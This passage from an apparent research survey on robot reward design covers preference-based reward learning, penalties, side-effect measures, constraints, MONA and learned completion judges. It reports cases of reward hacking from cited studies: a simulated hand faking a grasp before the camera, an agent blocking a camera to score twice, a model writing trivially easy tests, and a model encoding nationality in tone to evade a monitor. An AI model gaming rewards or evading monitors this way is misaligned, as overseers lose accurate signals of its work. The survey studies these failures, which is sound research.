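The experiments with human raters are more informative. In Pong and Breakout, raters prioritized hitting the ball over scoring. Under the learned reward, the agent could sometimes gain by dropping the ball, because the restart offered an easy hit. Hitting the ball matters only as a way to score, so this is a fairly clear case of a means becoming an end. Expectations may not fully explain even this case, since the instructions that Christiano and colleagues wrote for Breakout list hitting the ball first, and later raters may have had similar instructions.

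In Montezuma's Revenge, human raters penalized deaths, which the game's score ignores, and the agent became passive. More generally, raters preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. According to Ibarz and colleagues, this preference created "reward pits" that trapped the agent in repetitive behavior. Each game had only one run with human raters on the full number of comparisons. The raters made mistakes in 5 to 10 per cent of their choices, enough to hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge.

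Ibarz and colleagues found that the agent persistently exploited the reward model in these games only when the model was frozen. When the model keeps being updated, raters see new clips and can mark down a bad habit as it appears. Christiano and colleagues had seen a similar problem in Pong when all the simulated choices came from the start of training. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and repeated the same volley endlessly.

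In the theorems of Marklund and colleagues, raters always expect the best possible play to follow, so more comparisons wouldn't help. But a real person who has watched an agent sit on a ladder for a long time may stop expecting it to fetch the key. If so, continued feedback could correct some of the conflation without any change to the formula.

### Judging clips by regret

Knox and colleagues proposed changing the formula. In their account, people judge a clip by its regret, which is how much the actions in it fall short of the best ones available. When actions have predictable results, this is

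regret = V\*(start) − [sum of rewards in the clip + V\*(end)]

where V\* is now the return that the best policy would earn from a state onward. The chance of preferring clip 1 is 1/(1 + e^−(regret₂ − regret₁)).

Suppose an agent gets a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches a goal. In one clip it takes two steps toward the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the standard formula predicts that people will prefer each clip half the time. The first clip has no regret, because both steps bring the agent closer to the goal. Each step away has a regret of 2, because the agent loses 1 for the step itself and another 1 for the extra step it now needs to reach the goal. The second clip therefore has a regret of 4, and the regret formula predicts that people will prefer the first clip 98 per cent of the time.

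This also determines the constant added to each step's reward. If the reward were +1 per step instead of −1, the best policy would avoid the goal, and the step that enters it would have high regret. A preference for clips in which the agent reaches the goal would then contradict the formula, so people who choose those clips rule this reward out. Knox and colleagues prove that, with unlimited choices of this kind, the fitted reward has the same best policies as the true one, even when the discount factor is unknown.

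The formula assumes that people recognize the best actions when they see them. That is plausible for putting a cup on a shelf but less so for a task the rater couldn't perform. When luck is involved, the formula also assumes that people judge the decision rather than its outcome, so they would rate buying a lottery ticket poorly even if the ticket won.

Knox and colleagues tested the formula on the 1,812 choices that people had made about the delivery van. They measured prediction error by cross-entropy, where lower is better. Regret scored 0.57, summed reward 0.62 and random guessing 0.69, equivalent to giving people's actual choices a typical probability of about 57, 54 and 50 per cent. Regret describes people better than summed reward does, but it still predicts individual choices poorly. The participants had learned the rules and payoffs beforehand, but the task made the best route hard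 to work out, which puts the regret formula at some disadvantage.

The two formulas also produced different policies, mainly when data were scarce. With about 20 to 90 choices, the regret formula led to a near-optimal policy more often. With about 180 or more, both always did, although regret usually scored slightly higher. These results include a second batch of choices that the team collected specifically to help the standard formula. Without that batch, the standard formula did worse than random driving.

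Regret is harder to use than the standard formula because the values of the best policy change each time training adjusts the reward, and the method needs new estimates of them. Knox and colleagues did this on small grids by combining estimates from a set of policies prepared in advance. In 2023, they called doing it for tasks as complex as dialogue with a language model an open research challenge.

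### Mistaking the advantage for a reward

Knox and colleagues showed that if people judge by regret, fitting the standard formula to their choices gives an estimate of the optimal advantage. The optimal advantage is how much worse an action is than the best one available in the same state. It is 0 for the best action and negative for every other action.

Using the exact advantage as a reward would not change which policies are best, whatever the discount factor. No policy could collect more than 0 in total, and only one that always takes a best action would collect 0. This reward also makes learning faster, because it is the one that ideal potential-based shaping would produce. That may explain why the standard formula works so well in practice.

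This seems to contradict the theorem that the standard formula learns value, but the two results make different assumptions about how raters judge clips and what the reward model takes as input. Raters who judge by regret compare the end of a clip with its beginning, and a model that takes both the state and the action as input can express this as a reward for change. In the theorem of Marklund and colleagues, raters care about where the clip ends, and the learned reward depends only on the state, so it rewards the agent repeatedly for being in a promising position.

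Existing data don't settle which description fits people better. The main analysis by Knox and colleagues combined the values of the starting and final states into one number, so it shows that at least one of them matters but not which. Ibarz and colleagues left actions out of their model's input because including them hadn't improved performance. The input still contained some information about movement because it combined four consecutive images.

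A learned advantage is never exact, and its errors bring back the problem of the constant. If the best action in some states has a learned score slightly above 0, the agent may gain by going in circles. Knox and colleagues predicted that the policy's behavior would depend on the highest total score of any loop, meaning a path that returns to its starting point. If that total is positive, the policy should avoid ending the episode, and if it is negative, the policy should seek the end.

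They tested this in 1,080 runs on 90 small grid worlds. Each run compared a policy trained with the learned advantage as its reward against one that picks the action with the highest learned advantage in every state. The two performed differently in only 75 runs, and in 73 of those the loop correctly predicted which would do better. Mistaking the advantage for a reward was therefore usually harmless in these small worlds, and when it mattered, the cause was almost always a tendency to seek or avoid the end of the episode.

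Part of the remedy is to extend some clips past the end of the episode with steps in which nothing happens and the reward is 0. These steps give the scores a fixed reference point. Adding them moved the highest score in each state closer to 0, though not all the way, and improved the policies trained on the learned reward. Knox and colleagues warn that an arbitrary bias for or against ending the episode often remains.

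Picking the action with the highest learned advantage avoids the problem, because adding a constant to every action's advantage doesn't change which is highest. It also needs no further training. But it relies on people judging by regret, and every choice in these experiments came from a program written to judge that way.

### A separate term for the expected future

Both the regret formula and the advantage results depend on people having correct beliefs about the task. Marklund and Van Roy drop this requirement. They score each clip by its bootstrapped return:

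score = sum of rewards in the clip + V(final state)

Here V is the future reward the person expects, rightly or wrongly. Training fits r and V jointly as separate functions, and the robot then uses only r.

For example, a person wants a robot on a grid to reach some treasure quickly, but wrongly believes that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, next to the treasure. This person will favor clips that end at the left edge. A method that assumes the person's beliefs are correct must assign high reward to the left edge itself, which sends the robot there. With a separate V, the person's expectation accounts for the preference for the left edge, and r still rewards reaching the treasure.

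Marklund and Van Roy tested this with two simulated people and a robot on a grid of 25 squares. Both people wanted the robot to reach the top right corner and stay there, but only one believed it could pass through walls. Their choices differed, but the method recovered the same reward from both.

However, reducing the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 took about 15,000 comparisons. For comparison, Christiano and colleagues used 700 human choices for most of their simulated robot tasks and 5,500 for each Atari game. Learning was slower when expected future rewards were larger relative to immediate ones, and faster when both clips ended in the same state, because the expectations then cancel out. Developers could choose such pairs when they are available, which would also help the standard formula, but two clips from a real robot rarely end in exactly the same state.

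Marklund and Van Roy also worked out which formulas recover a usable reward from unlimited data, depending on how people really choose. For the results on regret, they assume the robot itself has correct knowledge of its environment.

| How people really choose | Standard formula | Regret formula | Bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| By summed reward | Yes | Not always | Yes |
| By regret, with correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
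| By regret, with mistaken beliefs | No | No | No |
| By summed reward plus expected future | Not always | Not always | Yes |

The bootstrapped return is the safest option in this table, at least when data are plentiful. It includes the standard formula as a special case, in which people expect nothing and V is 0 everywhere. But it doesn't help with people who judge by regret and have mistaken beliefs, because their expectations affect how they rate every action, not just the final state.

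It also doesn't determine which constant to add to the rewards when a task can end. The theory is about ranking endless streams of reward, and adding a constant to every reward doesn't change that ranking. The experiment shifted the learned rewards to a common scale before measuring the error. A developer whose robot can end an episode by finishing or by dropping the cup still needs fixed-length episodes or comparisons that include what happens after the end.

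The paper has no data on human choices, so the evidence that this formula describes people is indirect. If two clips start in the same state, actions have predictable results, and the person has correct beliefs, the regret formula and the bootstrapped return predict the same choices. The delivery-van data therefore give both some support. But those participants had just learned the rules, so the data provide little evidence about mistaken beliefs, which are the main reason to prefer the bootstrapped return.

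None of these formulas can recover a preference that raters had no chance to express. Marklund and Van Roy note that people often don't see everything the agent does, so their judgments can reward behavior that only looks good. A separate V could remove the credit for hovering beside the shelf, but it can't add a penalty for a scrape the camera didn't show.

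## The view that the reward must price how the task is done

The remaining view is that the base reward needs a separate penalty, either for damage such as a scraped cup or for the hard, fast movements that tend to cause it.

### Charging for time and charging for movement

A step penalty and an action penalty both subtract a little from the reward at every step, but they have opposite effects on the robot's speed. A step penalty is the same whatever the robot does, so the robot can lower the total only by finishing sooner. An action penalty grows with the speed or force of a movement, so the robot can lower it by moving gently, which usually takes longer.

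Suppose the gripper has to cover a distance D in T steps, at an even speed of D/T. Each step costs 1, plus c times the squared speed. The whole trip then costs

T × [1 + c(D/T)²] = T + cD²/T

The first term rises with T and the second falls. Their slopes cancel when cD²/T² = 1, so the total penalty is lowest at T = D√c steps. For D = 10, that is 10 steps at c = 1 and 5 steps at c = 0.25. Without the action penalty, the robot would go as fast as its motors allow.

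If the penalty per step is k instead of 1, the best speed is √(k/c), whatever the distance, so the developer has to quadruple c to halve the speed. A discounted completion bonus acts much like a per-step penalty of (1 − γ) times the bonus, so doubling the bonus makes the robot roughly 40 per cent faster if c stays the same. A developer who raises the bonus to make success more likely may therefore also get rougher movements.

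The penalty discourages haste because the formula squares the speed. If the penalty were c times the speed, the total for the trip would be cD however long it took, which would discourage detours but not haste. An unsquared penalty on force or acceleration does slow a robot down, though, because a slower trip needs less speeding up and braking.

### When staying still pays best

An action penalty also makes doing nothing attractive. Suppose the robot gets a bonus of B for covering the distance of 10, and the episode otherwise runs until a time limit. The table compares staying still with the best possible trip, ignoring discounting.

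| Step cost | c | Time limit | Staying still | Best trip | Bonus needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20 | 0 | B − 5 | More than 5 |
| 1 | 1 | 20 | −20 | B − 20 | Any |
| 1 | 1 | 12 | −12 | B − 20 | More than 8 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 12 | −12 | B − 10 | None |

In general, doing nothing earns the most reward when the smallest possible penalty for a trip exceeds the bonus plus the step penalties for waiting. A step penalty helps by reducing the return from waiting. But it also makes the policy accept some risk of failure, and it can again make dropping the cup at once the best choice if that ends the episode. In the second row, finishing would then be better only if the bonus and the failure penalty together exceeded 19.

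An attempt is less likely to be worthwhile for a robot in training than the table suggests, because the robot can't yet succeed reliably. With no per-step penalty and a bonus of 10 for success, an attempt that incurs 5 in other penalties is worthwhile only if it succeeds more than half the time. A beginner that succeeds one time in ten will learn to stay still, even though a skilled robot would earn a net 5 per attempt.

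### A small charge for using the gripper

A penalty on how the task is done can be small. At each step the gripper can open, close or stay as it is, and Luo and colleagues penalize gripper actions to discourage the policy from opening or closing it unnecessarily. An example configuration in the documentation for LeRobot, Hugging Face's open-source robotics library, which has its own version of their method, sets the penalty at 0.02.

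Luo and colleagues' USB task has a discount factor of 0.98 and ten steps per second. When a completion bonus of 1 is close, finishing one step later reduces its discounted value by about 0.02, the same as the penalty for one gripper action in the library's example. The penalties for letting go of a badly held connector and gripping it again would add up to 0.04, but if this took a second, the delay would reduce the bonus's value by about 0.18. At these values, the penalty would stop the robot from opening and closing the gripper needlessly without deterring it from a useful second try.

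This reward doesn't penalize force directly, but on some tasks the completion reward does so indirectly. When the robot pushes a memory card slightly too hard, the card tilts in the gripper and the insertion fails, so the policy has to learn to push gently to get the bonus. Scraping a cup doesn't cause failure in this way, so the completion reward doesn't discourage it.

### Learning the task before the penalties

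Freitag, Ceder and colleagues (2025), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions*, studied penalties that make a task hard to learn. In 15 simulated control tasks, they subtracted from the reward a penalty proportional to the total size of the robot's actions. On several tasks, policies trained on this reward from the start never learned the task, and most of their score came from the penalty term.

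One of these tasks is to keep an object spinning with a simulated finger. A standard algorithm called TD3 scored −80 on it. TD3 adds random noise to each action during training, and at the penalty weight used for scoring, that noise alone would lower the score by about 80 over 1,000 steps with two motors. This accounts for roughly the whole score, so the policy had almost certainly learned to hold still.

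Their remedy is a two-stage curriculum. The robot trains on the task reward alone until it has learned the task, then on the full reward. The training data keep the task reward and the penalty separate, so the second stage can reuse experience from the first. With the curriculum, TD3 scored 501 on the spinning task.

Freitag, Åkesson and Haghir Chehreghani (2026), in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, applied the idea to robot arms. They penalized large actions, abrupt changes in action, and what they call jerk, measured as the change in joint velocity from one step to the next, which is strictly closer to acceleration. Their reward is (1 − w) times the task reward plus w times the penalties. The table averages results from two learning algorithms.

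| Measure | Full reward from the start | Two stages |
|---|---|---|
| Success on four robot-arm tasks, w = 0.25 | 62.1% | 97.6% |
| Success of a mobile robot, three weights | 52.4% | 65.8% |
| Task reward on 12 control tasks, out of 1 | 0.419 | 0.594 |

The exact timing of the switch made little difference as long as the first stage was long enough. But when w was 0.75, success on the arm tasks fell to almost zero with or without the curriculum. Raising w from 0.25 to 0.75 makes the penalties nine times as heavy relative to the task reward. The curriculum didn't help at 0.75, probably because it changes what the robot learns first but not which policy has the highest return. If staying still has the highest return, the robot will eventually learn to do that in the second stage.

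These results are good evidence that a robot can learn a task despite penalties, but weaker evidence that it learns to act gently. The comparisons use success rates and combined rewards, and the combined reward can rise only because the robot succeeds more often. The experiments also used hand-written task rewards. A learned reward would add its own errors, which a policy could exploit in either stage.

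A penalty can easily bring back lingering, as the mobile robot shows. The robot has to drive to a goal at a preferred speed, smoothly and close to a planned path. Freitag and colleagues scored each of these qualities from −1 to 1 instead of from −1 to 0, so that the robot wouldn't learn to crash immediately to escape the penalties. As a result, driving well earns positive reward. In the 2026 version with w = 0.5, a robot that cruises at the preferred speed without accelerating earns 0.5 per step for speed and smoothness alone. Reaching the goal earns 10 and ends the episode, but delaying it by a step lowers the discounted value of that reward by only 0.1 at γ = 0.99.

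By that calculation, the robot should delay its arrival. The TD3 policies trained on the full reward from the start did take slightly longer per episode than those trained with the curriculum, and they collected slightly more reward without succeeding more often. A developer could remove this incentive by continuing to apply the driving terms after arrival, or by raising the reward for reaching the goal.

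### The box in the corner

Speed, force and jerk are properties of the movement, but some harm depends on what the robot leaves behind, which researchers call a side effect. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a small test for side effects. An agent on a grid gets a reward of 50 for reaching a goal and −1 for each step, and a box stands in its way. To take the shortest route, the agent must push the box down into a corner, where it is stuck for good. To take a longer route, the agent pushes the box to the right and could later push it back.

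A hidden score subtracts 10 if the box ends up in a corner and 5 if it ends up against a wall. The agent never sees these deductions. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) gives the totals:

| Route | Reward the agent sees | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| Push the box into the corner | 45 | 35 |
| Push the box aside | 43 | 43 |

Leike and colleagues trained two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, and both learned to get a high reward while ignoring whether the box could be moved back. They say this failure is to be expected, since neither algorithm has any means of avoiding it. The careless route earns only 2 more reward, because it saves two steps. Any penalty above 2 for trapping the box would reverse the choice. The penalty doesn't have to be exact, but someone or something has to recognize that trapping the box is bad.

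### Keeping other states within reach

Penalizing changes the agent can't undo doesn't solve the problem in the box world. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) points out that after pushing the box aside, the agent can push it back, but then stands on the other side of the box, so it can't return to the exact starting state. A penalty for losing the starting state would apply to both routes, and the careless one would still score 2 higher.

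Relative reachability asks how many states the agent has put out of reach, and how far. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) defines the reachability of a state s from a state x as

R(x; s) = the highest achievable average of γᵣᴺ

where N is the number of steps from x to s and γᵣ is a discount factor used only for this purpose. Reachability is 1 if the agent is already at s and 0 if it can never get there. The penalty compares the current state x with a baseline state b:

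penalty = average over all states s of max(0, R(b; s) − R(x; s))

The reward is then the task reward minus this penalty multiplied by a weight, β. The penalty is large when the box is in the corner, because every state with the box somewhere else has a reachability of 0. It is smaller when the box is pushed aside, because almost all those states remain reachable.

The choice of baseline causes most of the known failures. If b is the starting state, the agent has an incentive to stop other people from changing things. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* tests for this with a conveyor belt that carries a dish of sushi to a person who will eat it. An agent rewarded for keeping the starting state reachable may take the dish off the belt.

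Another choice for b is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. Leike and colleagues warn that an agent might then finish its task and undo the result to return to that state. A robot could put the cup on the shelf, collect the bonus and then put the cup back on the table.

The stepwise baseline avoids this by comparing the result of the agent's latest step only with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing on that step. But it removes the agent's reason to clean up. If a robot opens a cupboard to get the cup, the open door is part of the baseline from the next step on, so closing it earns no reward.

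Averaging over all states works on a small grid but is hopeless with camera images. Attainable utility preservation replaces the states with a set of n auxiliary goals, which can be random. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the return the agent could get on goal i after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. The reward becomes

R(s, a) − (λ/n) × Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

where λ is the weight of the penalty. An action costs more if it changes what else the agent could achieve. For example, if breaking the cup lowers the return on one of two auxiliary goals from 0.8 to 0, the penalty is 0.4λ.

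*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) tested this on larger grids of living cells, where the agent can create and destroy cells. Disturbing some fragile green patterns doesn't change the task reward, but it raises the side-effect score by about 4 per pattern. A single random auxiliary goal was enough for the agent to avoid many side effects. In an example from *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), an agent trained on the task reward alone destroys green cells on its way to the goal. The agent with the penalty starts from the same position and leaves them intact.

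Because it uses an absolute value, the formula also penalizes the agent for becoming more capable. This is deliberate, since it discourages the agent from gathering power, but it also penalizes a robot for picking up a useful tool. The method also treats doing nothing as harmless, though a robot carrying a full tray or a car on a motorway can do a lot of damage by doing nothing.

Neither method penalizes harm that makes no difference to the states or goals it uses. If a chipped cup looks the same to the camera and serves the auxiliary goals equally well, there is no penalty for chipping it. Designers who use these penalties don't have to name the cup, but the system still has to be able to detect the damage.

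### Limits instead of prices

A price always allows the robot to buy more of what the developer wanted to prevent. Some researchers therefore prefer constraints, which set a limit instead. The usual form is

maximize the expected return, subject to expected total cost ≤ d

where cost might measure force or collisions, and d is the budget.

For the trip of length 10, a speed limit of 2 means the robot takes 5 steps, the same as with an action penalty of c = 0.25 and a step cost of 1. If the developer later doubles the step cost, the robot with the penalty speeds up by about 40 per cent, while the robot with the limit stays at 2. The limit also doesn't penalize movement at or below that speed, so it gives the robot no reason to stay still.

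One common training method turns the constraint back into a penalty but adjusts its weight automatically, raising it when the robot exceeds the budget and lowering it when the robot stays well below. The developer then chooses d, which has a physical meaning, instead of a weight. But a budget on the expected total still permits an occasional violent movement if most attempts are gentle, so protecting a fragile cup would require a limit on every step.

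The safety limit in Luo and colleagues' low-level controller is of that sort. The controller pulls the arm toward a target position like a damped spring, so a distant target would produce a large force. Making the spring weaker would cost accuracy. They instead cap the distance between the arm and its target at Δ, which keeps the spring and damping force below

kₚΔ + 2k_dΔf

where kₚ is the stiffness, k_d the damping and f the control frequency. The limit holds even for random movements early in training, and the policy can't trade it for speed. For contact force, this is a stronger safeguard than any penalty.

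A constraint works only if the learning algorithm enforces it. Leike and colleagues tested this on an island where a robot breaks if it enters the water. At every step they gave the agent its distance from the water, which they wanted to stay above zero even during learning. A2C and Rainbow both learned to reach the goal, but each entered the water more than 100 times while learning because neither algorithm uses the distance.

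Freitag and colleagues also explain why they kept penalties. Energy use and smoothness have no natural threshold at which they become unacceptable. The developer just wants less jerk, and a limit doesn't reward further improvement once the robot is within it. Penalties seem better suited to such qualities, and limits to breakage or injury.

### Approving actions instead of paying for outcomes

All these methods still reward the robot for what happens later, so it can gain by setting up a later payment that the developer didn't intend. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose removing that incentive. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary training favors the action with the highest immediate reward plus expected future reward. MONA favors the action with the highest

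rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the approval of an overseer, who judges how useful the action is likely to be later. This amounts to setting γ to 0 and letting the overseer supply the foresight.

For a robot, this would remove the automatic preference for speed. A step cost is the same for every action, so it can't affect a choice based on one step alone, and a discounted bonus at the end would affect only the last step. The robot would hurry only if the overseer approved of the faster movement. An overseer who disliked the arm passing close to the crockery could rate that movement lower without quantifying the risk.

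Farquhar and colleagues tested the idea in three settings, giving MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning the same rewards. In one, a language model writes tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them, with one reward for valid, correct tests and another for passing them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests so simple that poor code could pass. It earned more reward than the MONA model, but its code did worse on a separate set of good tests.

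In the second setting, a model rewrites a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decides on the loan using only the rewritten text. In the synthetic data, nationality always predicts the correct answer, while cash flow predicts it 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalizes any mention of nationality. The model with ordinary training learned to signal nationality through tone, describing the same finances more critically for an applicant of one nationality than for another. When the researchers changed only the nationality, its performance fell sharply. The MONA model's performance hardly changed, and it did about as well as is possible without using nationality.

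The remaining setting is the most closely related to completion rewards. An agent has to push one of two blocks into a hole, and the episode ends when a camera detects a block going in. Each block earns 1 and each step subtracts 0.01. If the agent first pushes a block in front of the camera, the episode doesn't end and the agent can score twice. This increases the total reward if it takes fewer than 100 extra steps. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to obstruct the camera, while the MONA agent pushed in one block and the episode ended.

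The approval must not depend on what happens afterward. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried basing the approval score on the result when a fixed model made the decision. The trained model soon learned to influence the fixed model through its tone, and the hidden use of nationality returned.

MONA doesn't help when a single action is enough to cheat. In the programming task, the model could write code that lists the expected answers. A robot that scrapes the cup in one movement would get full approval if the overseer couldn't see the scrape. The size of a step therefore matters, and Farquhar and colleagues suggest making it the largest unit the overseer can judge accurately. A tenth of a second of arm movement is probably too short for a person to judge, and a whole attempt would bring back the original problem.

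The method also gives up strategies whose value the overseer can't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's 37th move against Lee Sedol, which experts at first took for a blunder. Robots might lose some of the speed that completion rewards produce, where that speed depends on movements that look wrong to a person. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, and see it as preparation for much more capable ones.

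### Does someone have to list every harm in advance?

One objection to making the reward depend on how a task is done is that nobody can write down everything that might go wrong. Leike and colleagues themselves call explicit lists of safety constraints labor-intensive and brittle. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025), for example, uses hand-written rules for a version of the box world. To describe when the box is stuck, the rules first have to define the four cells next to it, and they would be no use for a task involving a cup.

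Side-effect penalties answer part of the objection, since they apply to any box or cup without the designer having to list it. Leike and colleagues describe another approach, in which the agent treats the stated reward as incomplete evidence of what people want and acts cautiously when that evidence is ambiguous, such as in a situation the designer never considered. This has avoided side effects in toy problems, but an agent that is cautious about everything unfamiliar may not finish the task.

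It may also be enough to find out about harms as they occur. In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, the agent gets a description of the grid that never mentions safety, and has to work out its own safety rules from experience and a one-bit danger signal. The paper also uses text versions of the same problems, such as migrating a database. Nobody has to list the dangers beforehand, but something still has to detect each one when it happens. The agent also has to cause some harm to learn, which is acceptable in a simulator but less acceptable when it can damage other people's belongings.

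The objection is also weaker for robots than it first appears, because limiting a few physical quantities can prevent many kinds of harm. A limit on contact force protects the cup, the shelf and the wall, and a developer has to write it only once. It doesn't prevent harms that involve little force, such as putting a wet cup on a book.

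## Whether a learned judge can tell a finished task from one that looks finished

A limit on force can protect a cup, but every view so far still relies on a person, a simulator or a learned model to judge when the cup is on the shelf. If that judge mistakes unfinished work for finished work, the policy collects the full reward. If shortcuts come only from the judge's mistakes, a better judge should remove them, and developers could keep rewarding completion. The opposing view is that a policy in training will keep finding whatever mistakes remain, and that some skipped steps don't show in the result at all.

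### Where the errors come from

Labels based on elapsed time count every second of a demonstration as progress. If a person takes ten seconds to shelve a cup and hesitates for two of them, a label that runs from 0 to 1 rises by 0.2 during the hesitation. *Not All Actions Contribute Equally* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes three faults in human demonstrations of precise tasks, such as putting a peg in a hole: idling, drifting sideways and overshooting the target. A sideways drift moves the peg farther from the hole, but the label still rises.

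The same labels give no separate credit to a step that leaves no visible trace. A task in the benchmark *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, October 2026) shows how this could matter. A robot takes a medicine bottle from a bin, turns it so that a camera can see its QR code, and puts it in a basket. A time-based label rises during the scan only because the scan takes time. Once the bottle is in the basket, it looks the same whether or not the robot scanned it, so a model that sees only the current image scores both results the same, and a robot that skips the scan reaches that score sooner. A model with a memory of earlier images could detect the missing scan, but only if it was trained to treat the scan as necessary.

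Training on successes alone causes a different error. Suppose a robot carries a marker to a pen holder and drops it just outside. A model trained only on successes has seen similar images only in the last moments before completion, so it will probably give the miss a high score. Liang and colleagues measured the general effect by training a model on time labels from successful recordings and testing it on robots and scenes outside its training data. In successful attempts, the model's scores tracked time closely, with a correlation of 0.93. But on a scale from 0 to 1, the average final score was only 0.08 higher for successful attempts than for failed ones.

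People can misjudge completion too. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, using a reward fitted to human comparisons. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it. A reward model that matched the raters perfectly would have made the same mistake. The team solved the problem without changing the learning method, by adding lines to the scene that made depth easier for the raters to see.

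### How well judges score recorded attempts

*Robo-Dopamine* tested models on 180 recorded attempts by real robots to stack blocks, fold clothes and clear a desk. Each model had to sort the attempts into successes, partial successes and failures, and there were 60 of each. The paper's own model got 92.8 per cent right and GPT-5 got 83.9 per cent. Two earlier reward models, GVL and VLAC, got 37.2 and 33.9 per cent, hardly better than the 33.3 per cent expected from guessing.

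The paper attributes the low scores to the use of a single camera, which can't show a block when the hand covers it. With one camera, the paper's own model also scored 83.9 per cent, so its whole lead over GPT-5 comes from the extra views. The sorting rule may also have lowered the earlier models' scores. It counts an attempt as a success only if the final score is above 0.8 and the average over the last third is above 0.6, which penalizes a model whose scores fluctuate.

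A policy in training faces an easier check than the test on recordings, because it earns the completion reward as soon as its score reaches 0.95. One falsely high score is therefore enough, even if averaging would often have hidden it in the test on recordings.

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 2,831 recordings from 14 types of robot. Each model scored the final state from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion), and people had verified the correct score for each recording. The best model, which the team had trained for this purpose, was off by 0.67 points on average, compared with 0.69 for GPT-5 mini, 0.81 for GPT-5 and 1.61 for the weakest model. These general-purpose models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

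In this scheme, a 4 means the robot missed one minor requirement, so with an average error of two thirds of a point, many near-misses could pass as successes. The results were also uneven, and the best model's average error on one two-armed robot was 1.39 points.

Liang and colleagues tested whether a model can rank attempts at the same task from failed to partly successful to successful. They report Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. On recordings from three institutions, their Robometer model scored 0.64 and the two RoboReward models scored 0.50 and 0.47. If ties are ignored, Robometer ordered about 82 per cent of pairs correctly and the other two about 75 per cent.

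A model can do well on such tests and still reward the wrong task. Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *ARS*, made 500 simulated videos of a robot moving one of two objects. They paired each video with a correct instruction and with one that named the other object, for which the score should never rise. Robometer ordered the frames almost perfectly under the correct instruction, but its score also rose 76 per cent of the time under the wrong one. That figure counts even tiny rises, but the scores were also too close together, with the average final score under the correct instruction only 0.37 above the average peak under the wrong one.

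The October benchmark instead tests whether a model can follow a task through mistakes and recovery. Of its 3,156 recordings, 263 contain a mistake such as an empty grasp or a dropped object. The accompanying model keeps a memory of earlier images. On the bottle task, its average error was 0.033 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.035 for *SARM*, though *SARM* put the frames in a slightly better order. On a second task, handling parcels, its error was 0.011, against 0.018 for *SARM*, but only one of the 196 test recordings for that task contains a mistake.

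Every recording in this benchmark ends in success, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a judge can detect false completion. Its correct answers are also partly a convention. During a marked mistake, the target score falls no faster than it had been rising, so dropping a bottle lowers the score only slightly at first.

### When a policy trains against the judge

The accuracy figures above all come from existing recordings, but a policy in training produces new attempts and favors those that score highly. Suppose a classifier wrongly passes 1 per cent of images of unfinished work and checks ten images a second. If its errors were independent, an unfinished attempt lasting ten seconds would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one false success. Real errors are more likely to cluster in particular scenes, so they affect a robot only if it reaches one of those scenes. If it does, it earns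 a reward and learns to return.

Lee and colleagues provide the most useful comparison because they trained the same policy with rewards from people and from models. At first, the policy succeeded in moving a toy monkey onto a towel 5 per cent of the time and in opening a drawer 10 per cent of the time.

| Source of the reward | Moving the monkey | Opening the drawer |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 75% | 90% |
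| Their best model | 50% | 80% |
| Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

The Google model had the larger error on recordings, 0.91 against 0.67, and also trained the worse policies. In simulation, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a judge's accuracy on recordings and the success of policies trained with it. These results are good evidence that better judges help, but weaker evidence of how much of the gap to human rewards remains, since each figure in the table comes from 20 attempts and both gaps could be due to chance.

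They also found in simulation that a learned yes-or-no reward trained much worse policies than a learned progress score, although the true yes-or-no reward worked well. One likely reason is that a mistake distorts the reward more when there are only two possible scores. Scoring a near-miss as 5 instead of 4 gives the robot slightly too much reward, while calling it a success gives the robot the full reward.

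In experiments by Liang and colleagues, Robometer's rewards raised a robot's success at a one-stage task from 20 to 85 per cent within 45 minutes. The smaller RoboReward model raised it to 55 per cent. RoboReward often gave the highest score when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake. On a two-stage task, Robometer raised success from 20 to 70 per cent and RoboReward didn't raise it.

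Robometer's success here is surprising given how badly it did on Hu and colleagues' wrong-object videos. The scenes were different, and Liang and colleagues ended attempts using a separate success prediction, whereas the wrong-object test used progress scores. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues warn that a reward may improve a policy without representing progress faithfully, and that an accurate progress model may still be unsuitable for controlling a robot.

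The table below separates the tests on recordings from the experiments in which a policy could exploit the judge.

| Work | Test on recordings | Policy trained against the judge |
|---|---|---|
| *Robo-Dopamine* | 180 attempts | Yes, in simulation and on real robots |
| Lee and colleagues | 2,831 attempts | Yes, on two real tasks |
| Liang and colleagues | 976 attempts | Yes, in simulation and on real robots |
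| Wang and colleagues, on imprecise demonstrations | 240 pairs of moments | Yes, in simulation, with a separate bonus for success |
| Hu and colleagues | 500 videos, two instructions each | No, only on recordings that the judge had filtered |
| Wang and colleagues, on errors and recovery | 316 attempts | No |

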